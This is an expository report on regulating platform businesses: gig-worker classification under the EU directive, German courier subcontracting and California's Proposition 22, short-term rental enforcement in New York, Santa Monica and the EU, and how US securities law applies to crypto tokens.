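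Simet and Bacciarelli report that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps, and that the Commission estimates one in five of them is wrongly classified. On that estimate, an unconditional presumption would start by wrongly treating most platform workers as employees, including established tradespeople who find a few customers online, which gave governments a reason to hesitate. But the platform has the data on each person's work and can rebut the presumption far more easily than a courier can establish it. Whether it is worse to presume that freelancers are employees or to leave employees classified as self-employed depends on how easily genuine freelancers could get out of a status they didn't want, and a country would have to write that procedure too.

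The directive's rules on "algorithmic management" protect everyone who does platform work, so a driver found to be self-employed is still covered. A platform must tell the people who work through it which automated systems it uses and on what grounds it closes accounts, and only a human may decide to close one.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write all this into national law. Stawiska (2026) reported the next day for the news site EUobserver that only four had done so. Haász (2026), relaying the same survey in Hungary, names them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. On 1 December, Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch had listed only Estonia, Italy and Slovakia. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of the directive. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark,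 had not published a draft.

The delay hurts drivers in the other countries because, under general EU law, an individual can't normally enforce an untransposed directive against a private company. National judges must read existing law in line with the directive where they can, but a German driver can't yet enforce the presumption itself against Uber. The European Commission can take late governments to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 over its late law on whistle-blowers, but these cases take years. On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

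### Subcontractors as a way round the presumption

A presumption of employment helps workers whom a company classifies as self-employed, but it does much less for couriers who already have an employer. Couriers in Germany are now usually employees, and *The Regulatory Implications of Subcontracting Practices in Germany’s Location-Based Platforms* (2026) describes how this came about.

Uber tried independent drivers in Germany only briefly. Court rulings and the passenger transport law pushed it towards licensed car-hire firms, which own the vehicles and employ the drivers, while the app still sets fares, assigns trips and rewards or punishes drivers. In food delivery, Uber Eats has used only subcontractors since it arrived in 2021, and Wolt quickly replaced its own couriers with subcontractors' couriers. Lieferando, which used to employ its couriers directly, began switching to subcontractors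 in 2025. The rules against misclassification helped push companies towards subcontracting, because German law has no clear list of criteria for false self-employment and the penalties are heavy.

First-tier subcontractors often hire further subcontractors, and a courier may not know who the employer is. Many couriers are paid per delivery and get nothing for waiting, so they earn less than the minimum wage. Some work up to 15 hours a day to make up for it. Subcontractors commonly declare a "mini-job", a contract for up to €603 a month on which the employer owes no health or pension insurance, and pay the rest of the wage in cash. Couriers also told interviewers that their accounts disappeared when they tried to set up a works council. All of this was already illegal. These couriers fit the employment category, but they lacked an employer whom inspectors could find and courts could force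 to pay.

This account comes from researchers at Fairwork, a project that scores platforms out of ten on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. The scores allow a rough before-and-after comparison.

| Platform | How it engaged workers by 2026 | 2025 score | 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flink (groceries) | Direct employment | 3 | 7 |
| Lieferando (meals) | Increasingly subcontractors | 4 | 0 |
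| Wolt, Uber Eats (meals) | Subcontractors | 0 | 0 |
| Uber, Bolt (rides) | Car-hire firms | 0 | 0 |

The earlier scores are from Fairwork (2025). *Keine fairen Arbeitsbedingungen bei Bolt, Wolt, Uber und Lieferando* (Jaruszewski, 2026) gives the later ones and attributes Lieferando's fall to its switch to subcontractors. Fairwork awards a point only where it has evidence that a platform meets the standard, so Lieferando's zero means that it could not show it was treating couriers fairly. A company that stops cooperating with Fairwork would also lose points, and part of Flink's rise may come from better paperwork. Still, Lieferando lost every point it had after changing its hiring model. Fairwork (2026) found that the one delivery company that kept direct employment was also the only platform able to show that its workers earned the minimum wage after costs.

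One article of the directive covers subcontracting. It requires states to give workers hired through an intermediary the same level of protection as those who deal directly with the platform, using suitable mechanisms that may include making the platform jointly liable. German law already does something similar in construction, the meat industry and parcel delivery, where the company at the top of the chain is liable for minimum wages and social security contributions that its subcontractors fail to pay. But couriers still have to file a complaint and work out which company it should be against.

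The more drastic option is a duty to employ workers directly, which Germany imposed on slaughterhouses at the end of 2020 after repeated scandals. Jaruszewski reports that conditions there have since improved, and in January 2026 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected a challenge to the rule. In November 2025, the labour ministers of the German states voted to ask for the same rule for food delivery. The Bundesrat, the parliamentary chamber of the state governments, took up the request in 2026, and Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) support the proposal in *Employees without Employers*. Sell (2026), in *Die Essenslieferdienste waren auf der Tagesordnung im Bundesrat*, also reports opposition from Stefan Greiner, a labour law professor in Bonn, who thinks the court's decision establishes less than its supporters believe and will encourage politicians to dictate how companies in other industries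 organise themselves.

Under a direct-employment duty, couriers would no longer have to work out who their employer is. But the duty would create another legal boundary, because the proposals cover food delivery and leave out ride-hailing, where Uber has used the same arrangement for longer.

### A licence for transportation network companies

California had meanwhile created a category for the transport side of the business. Its cities license taxis, and the state's Public Utilities Commission licenses limousines and other pre-booked cars. Uber and Lyft arranged pre-booked rides in private cars, with drivers who held neither licence. The commission fined them in 2012 for operating without authority. In September 2013 it introduced the "transportation network company", an organisation that uses an app to connect passengers with drivers who use their personal vehicles.

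The licence belongs to the company, so a part-time driver needs no permit from the state. In return, the company must check drivers' criminal records, have their cars inspected, train them, enforce a ban on drugs and alcohol, and carry $1 million of liability insurance per incident. This suits spare-time drivers much better than a taxi licence does. Taxi firms resented the lighter rules, which did not cap the number of cars, control fares or require fingerprints for the background check. Most other states later passed laws on the same model.

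The insurance rule covered a driver who was providing the company's service, but nobody had settled whether that included driving with the app on while waiting for a request. On New Year's Eve 2013, an Uber driver who was logged in but had no passenger hit a family in a San Francisco crossing and killed six-year-old Sofia Liu. Uber said the driver was not providing services on its system at the time, and personal car insurance generally excludes commercial driving. A 2014 state law closed this gap by dividing a driver's time into periods. The $1 million cover applies once a driver has accepted a trip, and a lower level applies while the driver waits for one.

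The category settled who had to insure and inspect the cars but not who employed the drivers, so Dynamex and AB5 could still threaten the companies. It also established the distinction that the next law's pay guarantee would depend on.

### What Proposition 22 gives and withholds

Uber, Lyft and several delivery companies wrote Proposition 22 and put it on the November 2020 ballot, where about 59 percent of voters approved it after a record-breaking campaign. It makes app-based drivers independent contractors, regardless of AB5, if the company does not set their hours, require them to accept any particular trip, forbid them to work for competitors, or forbid them to hold any other lawful job.

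None of these conditions concerns the company's control over fares or whether drivers' work falls outside its usual business, the prong that Uber could not pass. Uber had already given drivers much of the freedom that the conditions describe. In 2021, once drivers' contractor status was secure, it withdrew the fare multiplier it had introduced in response to AB5 and showed destinations in advance only to drivers who accepted enough trips.

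In exchange, drivers received benefits that contractors don't normally have. The company must guarantee earnings of at least 120 percent of the minimum wage for "engaged time", plus 30 cents a mile, adjusted for inflation. It pays towards health insurance for drivers who average at least 15 engaged hours a week, with the full contribution starting at 25 hours, and it insures them against accidents on the job. Drivers do not get overtime, state unemployment insurance, paid sick leave or full repayment of expenses.

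Engaged time starts when a driver accepts a request and ends when the trip is complete, so waiting does not count. In 2021, the state minimum wage for large employers was $14 an hour, which made the guaranteed rate $16.80. Suppose a driver that year was logged in for 40 hours, 27 of them engaged and 13 waiting, and drove 400 miles on trips and another 200 between trips.

| Calculation for the sample week | Result |
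|---|---|
| Guarantee for time: 27 hours × $16.80 | $453.60 |
| Guarantee for distance: 400 miles × $0.30 | $120.00 |
| Total guarantee | $573.60 |
| Per engaged hour, after costs of 30 cents on each engaged mile | $16.80 |
| Per logged-in hour, before costs | $14.34 |
| Per logged-in hour, after costs of 30 cents on all 600 miles | $9.84 |
| Per logged-in hour, after costs of 56 cents on all 600 miles | $5.94 |

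The 56 cents is the rate the federal tax authority allowed for business driving in 2021. It includes depreciation and insurance, so it overstates what a trip costs someone who would own the car anyway. An employee earning the minimum wage, paid for all 40 hours and reimbursed at 56 cents a mile, would receive $896, $322.40 more than the guarantee. At 30 cents a mile, the employee would receive $740, $166.40 more than the guarantee.

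The guarantee is a floor, so the company adds money only if the driver's fares over the pay period total less than the guaranteed amount. Tips are extra. This driver would also qualify for the full health contribution if the other weeks of the quarter were similar. The table shows the minimum the law guarantees when fares are low, and a driver in a busy city may earn well above it.

### Evidence on pay and hours

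Ken Jacobs and Michael Reich of the University of California, Berkeley, made a similar calculation a year before the vote. *The Uber/Lyft Ballot Initiative Guarantees only $5.64 an Hour* (2019) assumed that drivers spend about a third of their time waiting, and deducted mileage, payroll taxes and the value of missing benefits. It estimated the guaranteed minimum rather than what drivers take home. *Prop 22 Depresses Wages and Deepens Inequities for California Workers* (2022), by the research institute PolicyLink and the campaign group Rideshare Drivers United, used trip records volunteered by drivers and put their actual net earnings at $6.20 an hour. The sample was small and the campaign group had opposed the measure, so the figure may not be typical. The similarity of the two figures is weak evidence that either is accurate, because both depend heavily on the tax authority's mileage rate.

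The companies usually publish earnings per engaged hour before expenses, and those figures are several times higher. Both sides can be right about the same driver, because they disagree mainly over whether waiting is work. The British judges in Aslam held that it was. The companies reply that a Californian driver may be logged in to Uber and Lyft at once, or at home with the app open, and that an employer who had to pay for such hours would limit them. During the 2020 campaign Uber forecast that employing its drivers would cut their number by about three quarters. Uber had an interest in that forecast, but companies would plausibly limit the hours they had to pay for, and this has since happened to some extent in New York City.

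New York kept its drivers as contractors and in 2019 began setting a minimum payment per trip. The formula divides an allowance for time and distance by the share of working time that drivers spend with a passenger. If that share is 58 percent, an allowance of $10 becomes a payment of $17.24, which also covers waiting time. Because a lower share raises what companies owe on every trip, the formula also gives them a reason to keep idle drivers off the road. In 2024 Uber and Lyft repeatedly locked drivers out of their apps at quiet times. Drivers who could log in were better paid for their waiting time, but others lost hours they had counted on. Companies can thus offer flexible hours under Proposition 22 partly because they don't pay drivers for waiting.

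Some of the promised benefits have also been hard to collect. In a 2021 survey by PolicyLink and Rideshare Drivers United, about one in ten drivers received the health contribution. Drivers must claim it and show that they hold a qualifying policy, which excludes cover from another job or from the state's programme for low earners. The news site CalMatters found in 2024 that no state agency was checking whether companies provided what the law requires. The labor commissioner, who pursues unpaid wages, was rejecting drivers' claims because the office handles only those of employees. A driver who disputes a company's calculation has to go to court or private arbitration.

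Unions and drivers challenged the measure itself, and a trial judge struck it down in 2021. They argued mainly that California's constitution gives the legislature unlimited power over workers' compensation, so voters could not take drivers out of that system. In July 2024 the Supreme Court of California unanimously rejected this argument because voters share the power to make laws. The court did not consider whether the measure was fair to drivers.

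The California legislature can amend Proposition 22 only by a seven-eighths vote, and only in line with the measure's purpose. The original text treated a law on collective bargaining as an amendment, but an appeal court removed that clause in 2023. This made possible a deal in October 2025, when California gave ride-hailing drivers the right to form unions while remaining contractors. The companies accepted this alongside a bill they wanted, which cut the $1 million of cover they had to carry for passengers and drivers injured by an uninsured motorist to $60,000 a person.

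## Home-sharing and the duties placed on booking platforms

The legal category of home-sharing hosts was often clear, whereas disputes over ride-hailing were mostly about which category the drivers belonged to. New York City has restricted lets of under 30 days in ordinary homes since the late 1960s, so a person who rented out a whole flat for the weekend was breaking the law, whatever the website called the arrangement. The city struggled to find these people among tens of thousands of hosts. Platforms such as Airbnb knew every host's name, address and bookings, but the law on online intermediaries made it hard to impose duties on the companies.

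### Hotel rules in ordinary homes

Hotels must meet several sets of rules, and each set was a poor fit for short-term home lets in a different way.

| Rule | What a hotel must do | What happened when people let their homes |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning (planning rules on which activities may go where) | Open only where the city allows lodging businesses | Many hosts lived in residential zones that forbid paid short stays |
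| Fire and building safety | Provide exits and alarms suited to strangers, and admit inspectors | The building had approval for permanent residents only, and no inspector came |
| Licensing | Register before opening | Some laws covered only larger establishments; elsewhere hosts ignored the requirement |
| Lodging tax | Add the tax to the bill and pay it to the city | Hosts often owed the tax and seldom declared it |

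Few cities could enforce these rules one home at a time. Unlike a hotel, a flat that takes paying guests has no sign or front desk to identify it. Airbnb gave guests the exact address only after they booked. An inspector who found the flat still had to show that the occupants were paying guests.

In 2010, New York State barred rentals of under 30 days in most apartments, but hosts widely defied the ban, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. The NYC Office of Special Enforcement, which polices illegal rentals, estimates in *New Report Sheds Fresh Light* (2025) that by 2018 the big platforms carried 60,000 illegal listings and hosts were using up to 18,000 permanent homes for such rentals.

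New York City passed a law requiring booking sites to share information about their hosts, but a judge blocked it before it could take effect in February 2019 (Wachsmuth, Combs and Kerrigan, 2019, *The Impact of New Short-term Rental Regulations on New York City*). A narrower version now requires the sites to report every quarter on listings for whole homes or for three or more guests.

### Airbnb as an intermediary in EU law

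In France, an association of tourism and accommodation businesses complained that Airbnb was acting as an estate agent without the professional licence that French law requires. Airbnb ran its platform from Ireland and replied, as Uber had in Spain, that it was an online service and that EU law protected it from such national restrictions.

The European Court of Justice agreed with Airbnb in December 2019. As in the Uber case, it started from the principle that an online service loses its protection if it is an integral part of a larger service of another kind. *France cannot require Airbnb to hold an estate agent's professional licence* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2019), the press release on the ruling, lists three reasons why Airbnb was different. Its main product was a tool for presenting and finding places to stay, which people then used to make rental agreements. Hosts and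 guests had other ways of finding each other, some of them long-standing. And nothing in the case file indicated that Airbnb set or capped the rent.

Airbnb also offered insurance, payment handling and a price-estimating tool, but the judges treated these as extras. Unlike Uber, Airbnb had no "decisive influence" over prices or over which homes appeared on its site.

The argument about other channels describes the market poorly. People could let a spare room before Airbnb existed, but far fewer did, and cities were worried about the numbers. The court, however, was asking whether the accommodation could exist without the platform, and it plainly could.

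France could not enforce its estate-agent law against Airbnb because it had never notified the European Commission that it would apply the law to online companies based elsewhere in the EU. The duty to notify applied even though the law was older than the EU directive that created the duty. The ruling did not protect hosts, and the court has since accepted that a shortage of rental housing can justify proportionate limits on them. Cities could therefore regulate hosts, but they struggled to find them and were restricted in what they could demand of Airbnb.

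### Santa Monica's rule on bookings

American platforms relied instead on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars anyone from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. A city that fined Airbnb for carrying an illegal host's advertisement would be treating it as the publisher.

Santa Monica, a Californian beach city of 90,000 people, had about 1,400 Airbnb listings. In 2015 it banned rentals of 30 days or less unless a licensed host stayed in the home with the guests. The first version of the ordinance also forbade platforms to "advertise" or "facilitate" unauthorised stays. Airbnb and HomeAway, another holiday-rental site, sued. A similar dispute in San Francisco ended when the platforms agreed to a rule against booking unlawful stays.

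In January 2017 Santa Monica rewrote its ordinance along the same lines. The new version did not mention the content of listings. It required platforms to collect the lodging tax, give the city regular data on listings and bookings, refuse any booking for a home missing from the city's registry, and take no fees for services connected with such a stay. A platform that did all this would be presumed to comply with the law.

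The platforms argued that they would still have to monitor their users' listings to compare them with the registry. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected this argument in *HomeAway.com v. City of Santa Monica* (2019). Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote that a court should look at what the duty actually requires. The platforms only had to check each booking request when it came in, and such requests are internal, not public. Although no request would have existed without a user's listing, that was not enough to support the platforms' argument.

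The platforms also argued that the city was in effect forcing them to delete listings, because no sensible company would keep advertising homes that nobody could book. Nguyen accepted that they would probably delete the listings but treated this as their own business decision. If such practical pressure were enough for immunity, internet companies could escape most local regulation. The judges also rejected a free-speech claim because processing a booking is conduct, not expression.

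In the blog post *Ninth Circuit Chunks Another Section 230 Ruling*, law professor Goldman (2019) noted that a trial judge had reached the same result for San Francisco in 2016, but criticised the Ninth Circuit opinion's "overexpansive language". The breadth matters because many online marketplaces make their money by handling sales, so a government that may not regulate what they publish can regulate the sales instead and get much the same result. However, the Santa Monica rule placed only a light burden on platforms, which had to look up an address in a list the city maintained but did not have to judge whether a host was telling the truth.

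### The steps of Local Law 18

New York is outside the Ninth Circuit, but it drafted its law in the same way. The New York City Council's *Local Law 18* (2022) requires platforms to check each home against the city's records before they take any money. Enforcement began on 5 September 2023, about a month after a judge dismissed Airbnb's lawsuit against what it called a "de facto ban", according to Skift's *NYC Enforcement Boss on Short-Term Rental Law*.

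1. The host applies to the Office of Special Enforcement. The applicant must be a person, not a company, and must live in the home permanently. Tenants must certify that their lease does not forbid short lets.
2. The office checks the building's records for dangerous violations of the building and fire codes. It refuses rent-regulated flats, public housing and any building whose owner has put it on a list of prohibited buildings. If the home passes, the host receives a registration number.
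3. The host gives the number to the platform. The platform sends it to the city's verification system with the host's legal name, the address and the web address of the listing. If everything matches a valid registration, the system returns a confirmation number.
4. Without that check, the platform may not charge or collect a fee for the stay. The penalty is up to $1,500 per transaction, or up to three times the fee if the platform can prove what the fee was.
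5. Every month the platform reports the listing and the confirmation number for each transaction.

For hotels and other buildings approved for short stays, the platform can check a separate list instead. An unregistered host faces a penalty of up to $5,000 or three times the rental revenue, whichever is less.

The law changed little about what hosts were allowed to do. Older codes already limited short stays in a home to two guests, with the permanent resident present, and someone with a spare bedroom can still let it. The new law does not order platforms to delete anything, but under it a computer would block illegal transactions, so the city no longer had to prove each violation afterwards.

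### The EU's registration number

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1028* (2024), which has applied since 20 May 2026, also relies on a registration number but requires fewer checks before the first guest arrives. Countries do not have to use the system, but any country that wants regular data from platforms must set up a registration procedure that follows the regulation and may not demand the data in any other way.

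Hosts declare the address, the type of home, whether it is their main residence and how many guests it holds. They automatically get a registration number at once, and the authorities can verify the declaration later. The platform must ask each host whether the home is in an area that requires registration. If the host says yes, the platform must obtain the number before publishing the listing and must display it. Automated tools compare the host's answer with an official list of areas. After publication, the platform must make reasonable efforts to check numbers at random and report invalid ones to the authorities.

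Each month the platform also sends a national contact point each home's address, registration number and listing link, along with the number of nights it was let, the number of guests and their countries of residence. Small platforms with fewer than 4,250 listings report quarterly. If a host does not correct false information, the authority can suspend the registration number and order platforms to remove the listing.

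| | Local Law 18 | Regulation (EU) 2024/1028 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the host gets a number | The city reviews proof of residence and the building's records | Nothing beyond the host's declaration and any documents the country requires |
| What the platform checks | Every home, before taking a fee | That a host who needs a number has supplied one; random checks of validity afterwards |
| What the platform reports | Each transaction, with its confirmation number | Nights and guests for each home |
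| Penalties for platforms | Set in the law, per transaction | Set by each country |

The European system is less of a burden on honest hosts but makes false declarations easier. EU law has long barred governments from making platforms monitor everything their users post, which helps explain why the checks are random. The monthly data may prove more useful than the checks. In a city that caps lets at 90 nights a year, a host could previously get around the cap by spreading bookings over several websites. Now the same registration number should appear in each site's reports, so the city can add up the nights.

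Countries and cities still decide whether to allow short lets, how many nights to permit, and what planning, safety and tax rules apply. Their limits on hosts must be proportionate, and EU judges expect data to support them. Conventus Law notes that Italy already issues a national identification code that could serve as the registration number. The Commission has until May 2031 to evaluate the system. It covers a large market, with guests spending 951.6 million nights in short-term rentals booked through platforms in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *Online rental platforms face tougher checks as EU data-sharing laws debut* (2026).

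Both laws depend on the platform being part of the transaction. The EU regulation expressly excludes websites that merely put hosts and guests in touch, and Local Law 18 penalises taking a fee. A host who advertises on a free notice board and takes cash can break the law unnoticed, as hosts could before, but will reach far fewer potential guests.

### Listings before and after enforcement in New York

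Every count shows a steep fall in home-sharing in New York, but the counts measure different things. The NYC Office of Special Enforcement compares more than 38,000 active listings on one site at the start of 2023 with about 3,000 registrations in 2025. Its *New Report Reveals Number of New Yorkers Registered to Host* (2026) puts the number of registered hosts at more than 3,500 by June 2026. CRE Daily's *NYC Short-Term Rentals Still Down 85% Since 2023 Crackdown* (2026) starts from roughly 23,000 listings. *What did Banning Airbnbs in NYC Accomplish?* (2026), a data analyst's study, shows Airbnb listings falling from almost 13,000 to around 1,600. Registrations and listings are not equivalent because a registered host may take no guests, and some of the counts include rooms or longer stays. Estimates usually put the fall between 80 and 92 percent.

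San Francisco's registration rule, which Airbnb also helped to enforce, had a much smaller effect than New York's. *How do short‐term rental regulations affect market outcomes?* (Bibler, Teltser and Tremblay, 2025) compared the city's listings with those in surrounding cities that had no such rule. Availability fell by 20 to 27 percent and nights booked by 22 to 31 percent, with larger falls among commercial hosts. The rule that Airbnb helped to enforce in San Francisco is less strict, since it lets residents rent out their whole home for part of the year, while New York requires them to be there.

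Chicago began using data to enforce its short-term rental rules in March 2017, nine months after they took effect, and professional hosts' activity then fell more steeply. NBER's *Tracking the Impact of Short-Term Rental Regulation* puts the total decline after 22 months at about 14 percent for professional hosts and 19 percent for individuals.

*What did Banning Airbnbs in NYC Accomplish?* followed New York's banned listings to January 2024 and found that 44 percent had left Airbnb, 42 percent had switched to a minimum stay of 30 nights, 7 percent offered a private room, and 7 percent were still taking short stays, some of them legally. A let of 30 nights is outside the law's definition of a short-term rental, so the hosts who switched needed no registration. Their flats might house a visiting nurse for a month, but they are still not available to someone who wants a year's lease. Guests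 also moved across the river to Jersey City and Newark, where Airbnb activity has risen by 241 percent since enforcement began.

### Rents and house prices

Supporters of Local Law 18 promised that it would return homes to city residents, and research elsewhere gives them some support. *Enhancing Regional Airbnb Trend Forecasting Using LLM-Based Embeddings* (2025) cites neighbourhood-level studies from Barcelona, Los Angeles and Portugal that link more Airbnb listings to more expensive housing. In Barcelona, Garcia-López and colleagues estimated that Airbnb had raised rents by 1.9 percent in the average neighbourhood and by about 7 percent in the tenth of neighbourhoods with the most listings.

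Some cities in Los Angeles County restricted home-sharing and others did not, so Koster and colleagues compared homes just either side of the city boundaries, where little else should change abruptly. The restrictions halved the number of listings and lowered house prices by about 2 percent, with a similar effect on rents. In Irvine, California, a 2018 ban reduced long-term rents by about 3 percent over nearly two years, according to a study reported in To Vima's *New York's Airbnb crackdown* (2025). That study controlled for the pandemic, but its data come partly from that period.

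*What did Banning Airbnbs in NYC Accomplish?* compares asking rents in neighbourhoods that had many Airbnbs with rents in neighbourhoods of the same borough that had few, before and after enforcement, controlling for new construction. Its best estimate is that the ban saved a typical renter $52 a year, with a confidence interval from a loss of $71 to a saving of $175. Even $175 is about 0.3 percent of a year's rent at Manhattan's median of $4,700 a month.

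This design misses any fall in rents that the compared areas share. If a flat in Midtown returns to the market and a tenant moves there from a part of Manhattan with few Airbnbs, rents may ease a little in both places. But a large effect is unlikely, because short-term rentals were 0.59 percent of the city's rental homes. If every banned listing had become an ordinary tenancy, the gain would have equalled about five months of normal building, and 42 percent of those listings switched to 30-night stays instead.

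City officials prefer to compare the 38,500 Airbnb units with the city's roughly 40,000 vacant apartments, which makes the number of listings look large. But many of those units were spare rooms or homes whose residents were briefly away, and would not have gone to a new tenant. Airbnb points out that rents have reached record highs since the law took effect, but that alone is weak evidence of the law's effect, because rents might have risen without it too.

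### Hotel rates and hosts' lost income

Hotels benefited most clearly from the law, but estimates of how much they gained vary widely. *Special Interests vs. the Public Interest* (Salinger, Latham and colleagues, 2024), a report that Airbnb commissioned, cites a working paper that attributed a 14.4 percent rise in room rates to the law. A study in the European Journal of Political Economy put the increase at up to $19 a night, according to Boing Boing's *NYC hotels pocket billions after helping push through Airbnb ban* (2025). That is about 7 percent of the $283 average rate that To Vima gives for July 2025. The average had risen by only 7 percent over the previous two years, so the higher estimate would mean that rates would have fallen without the law. The city was also paying for tens of thousands of migrants to stay in hotels, which kept rooms full, and the hotel association blames rising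 costs for the higher rates.

Salinger and colleagues also estimate that hosts lost $197 million after expenses and taxes in the first year, or about $7,900 for each of 25,000 missing listings, attributing the entire year-on-year fall in stays to the law. Much of the lost income came from lets that had been illegal for decades, but losing it still hurt the people who relied on it. In Southeast Queens, near JFK airport, 63 percent of homes are owner-occupied, and the short lets were often spare floors. The 2026 rent study estimates that a lost listing was worth about two months of the local median income in the richest fifth of the city's postcodes and almost six months in the poorest fifth.

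Hosts have made this case in the local press. City Limits' *57,000 Empty Apartments and Not a Word of Apology* (2026), an opinion article, describes short-term letting as what allows many families to keep their homes. A reply the following month, City Limits' *Protect NYC's Short-Term Rental Rules* (2026), objects that looser rules would attract investors and private equity firms. There is evidence of both groups in New York, where the city reports that 67 percent of its summonses for violations went to companies and 76 percent of registered hosts own the home they share.

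Airbnb's latest proposal is aimed at the family hosts. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Brian Chesky, asked New York City to let people rent out their primary homes where the lease permits it, and offered to collect the hotel tax. City Hall refused within days. EconoTimes' *NYC Keeps Short-Term-Rental Rules as Chesky Seeks Primary-Home Rentals* (2026) quotes its statement that homes should not be "investment opportunities for predatory actors". That objection does not really address a proposal limited to primary homes.

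Stein, Mironova and colleagues (2025) make a better argument in *Homes, Not Hotels*. They say that if owners could let a house without being there, buyers would pay more for one- and two-unit homes, which would also push up rents. A limit on nights would weaken that incentive, and the city could enforce it using the platforms' records. But the city would still have to verify that the host lived in the home. Of the applications it refused for uncorrected mistakes, 74 percent involved people who could not prove that they lived there.

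## Crypto tokens, the securities test and the laws written to replace it

A crypto token is an entry on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep together so that no single company has to run it. Whoever holds the right cryptographic key can transfer the entry to someone else. A token can stand for almost anything, including money, a claim on dollars in a bank, a concert ticket or a share of a company's profits, and most of these already belong to a regulated category. With tokens, regulators again had to decide what the product was, whereas New York already knew what an illegal weekend let was and only had to find the host.

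Whether a token counts as a security can also change while the token stays the same. A company may sell tokens to pay for software it has not written yet, and five years later people may spend the same tokens to use the finished software. All crypto tokens together were worth about $1.9 trillion in early December 2026, according to the price data beside CoinLab's *SEC's Atkins signals formal rules for tokenized securities* (2026), less than half their peak of over $4 trillion in October 2025.

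### What an issuer of securities owes its buyers

A security is, roughly, a financial stake in something that other people run, such as a share or a bond. The managers know far more than the buyer about whether the buyer will get the money back. Congress addressed this imbalance after the crash of 1929 with the Securities Act of 1933. Unless an exemption applies, the Act requires a company that offers securities to the public to register the offer and publish a prospectus on its business, finances, managers and risks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces the Act but does not judge whether the investment is a good one. If a company fails to register securities when it should have, buyers can sue to get their money back.

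A second law, from 1934, regulates the exchanges and brokers that handle resales. So a token's classification determines what its issuer must publish and which trading sites may list it.

The statutes list what counts as a security, including "stock", "note" and the much vaguer "investment contract", which they don't define. Congress wanted to reach investments "in whatever form they are made and by whatever name they are called", as the Supreme Court put it in a passage quoted in the Justice Department's *SEC v. Edwards* brief. Courts usually turn to "investment contract" when someone sells something unusual.

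### The Howey test and three tokens

The test for an investment contract comes from the Supreme Court's *Securities & Exchange Commission v. W. J. Howey Co* (1946). A Florida company sold narrow strips of citrus land, often to guests at a hotel it owned. Most buyers also signed a contract under which a sister company tended the trees, sold the fruit and sent them a share of the profit. The buyers lived far away and knew nothing about growing oranges. The justices held that the company had sold them investment contracts, although the documents described sales of land and services.

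Under this functional test, an investment contract is any contract, transaction or scheme in which people invest money in a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. The 1946 wording required the profits to come "solely" from the efforts of others, but later courts have found it enough if other people's managerial work decides whether the venture succeeds. Judges have since found investment contracts in sales of beavers, chinchillas and receipts for Scotch whisky, according to *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026), by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives. In the chinchilla sales, the security was the package of an animal and a promise to make money from it, not the animal itself.

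| Element | Token sold to fund an unbuilt network | Bitcoin | Dollar stablecoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment of money | Yes | Yes | Yes, usually a dollar per token |
| Common enterprise | Usually: the issuer pools the proceeds to build the network | Hard to find: nobody collects the buyers' money for a project | Arguable: the issuer pools the dollars in a reserve |
| Expectation of profit | Yes, if the issuer presents the token as something that will gain value | Often | No: the token should stay at one dollar |
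| Efforts of others | Yes: without the team there is no network | No: nobody manages it | The issuer manages the reserve, but holders don't profit from this |
| Usual result | Investment contract | Not a security | Not a security |

The messaging company Telegram raised $1.7 billion by promising tokens for a blockchain it was still building. It argued that it had sold them only to wealthy investors under an exemption from securities registration, and that the tokens would be an ordinary currency by the time the public could buy them. In 2020 a federal judge in New York found that the early buyers had bought the tokens to resell to the public at a profit, treated the whole plan as one scheme, and stopped the launch.

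Bitcoin's price depends on the work of programmers who maintain its code and "miners" who process payments in return for new coins. But none of them sold it with a promise to make it valuable, and courts don't count routine or clerical work as managerial effort. There is also no issuer who could file a prospectus. A business built on bitcoin can still fall under securities law. In 2011 and 2012, Trendon Shavers took in other people's bitcoin and promised returns of up to 7 percent a week. A court held that the investments he sold were investment contracts, and his business turned out to be a Ponzi scheme.

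A stablecoin is a token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar, and most holders want it for making payments or holding money between trades. It must pass a second test besides Howey, because an issuer's promise to pay a dollar on demand closely resembles a "note". Since 1990 the Supreme Court has presumed that notes are securities unless the issuer shows that they serve a commercial or consumer purpose rather than an investment one. Paying a high rate of interest makes a stablecoin more likely to count as a security under both tests.

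### Ripple, Terraform and the resold token

When a company sells tokens as an investment, it is unclear whether a stranger who later buys one on an exchange is buying a security. Two judges in the same Manhattan courthouse gave different answers within three weeks in July 2023.

Ripple Labs, a San Francisco payments company, financed itself partly by selling a token called XRP, and the SEC sued it in 2020. In SEC v. Ripple Labs, Judge Analisa Torres held that XRP was not in itself an investment contract, and she judged each type of sale separately. Ripple had sold about $729 million of XRP directly to hedge funds and other institutions. These sales met the Howey test because the buyers knew they were paying Ripple, which had told them it would use the money to increase demand for XRP. Ripple had sold another $757 million on exchanges, where software matches buyers with sellers anonymously.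 These buyers could not know whether their money went to Ripple or to another holder, and Ripple accounted for less than 1 percent of XRP trading. Torres held that they had not been led to expect profits from Ripple's efforts in particular.

The result is awkward because it gave the protection of securities law to hedge funds but not to the general public, whom the law was mainly meant to protect. Judge Jed Rakoff raised this problem in SEC v. Terraform Labs. Terraform had issued TerraUSD, a stablecoin with no dollar reserve, which relied on traders swapping it for a second token, Luna, whenever its price moved away from a dollar. An associated lending scheme paid TerraUSD depositors nearly 20 percent a year. Rakoff declined to distinguish between the coins based on how they were sold. Terraform had told everyone that its work would make the tokens profitable, and people who bought on an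 exchange had as much reason to believe this as those who bought from the company.

Part of the disagreement came from the facts and the stage of each case. Terraform had advertised to the public unusually heavily, and Rakoff was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so he had to assume the SEC's allegations were true, whereas Torres had the full evidence. But Rakoff reached the same view on the evidence that December, and the two approaches cannot both be right for an ordinary exchange buyer who has read the issuer's website. Under Torres's approach, the website matters little if the buyer can't identify the seller, while under Rakoff's it is the main evidence.

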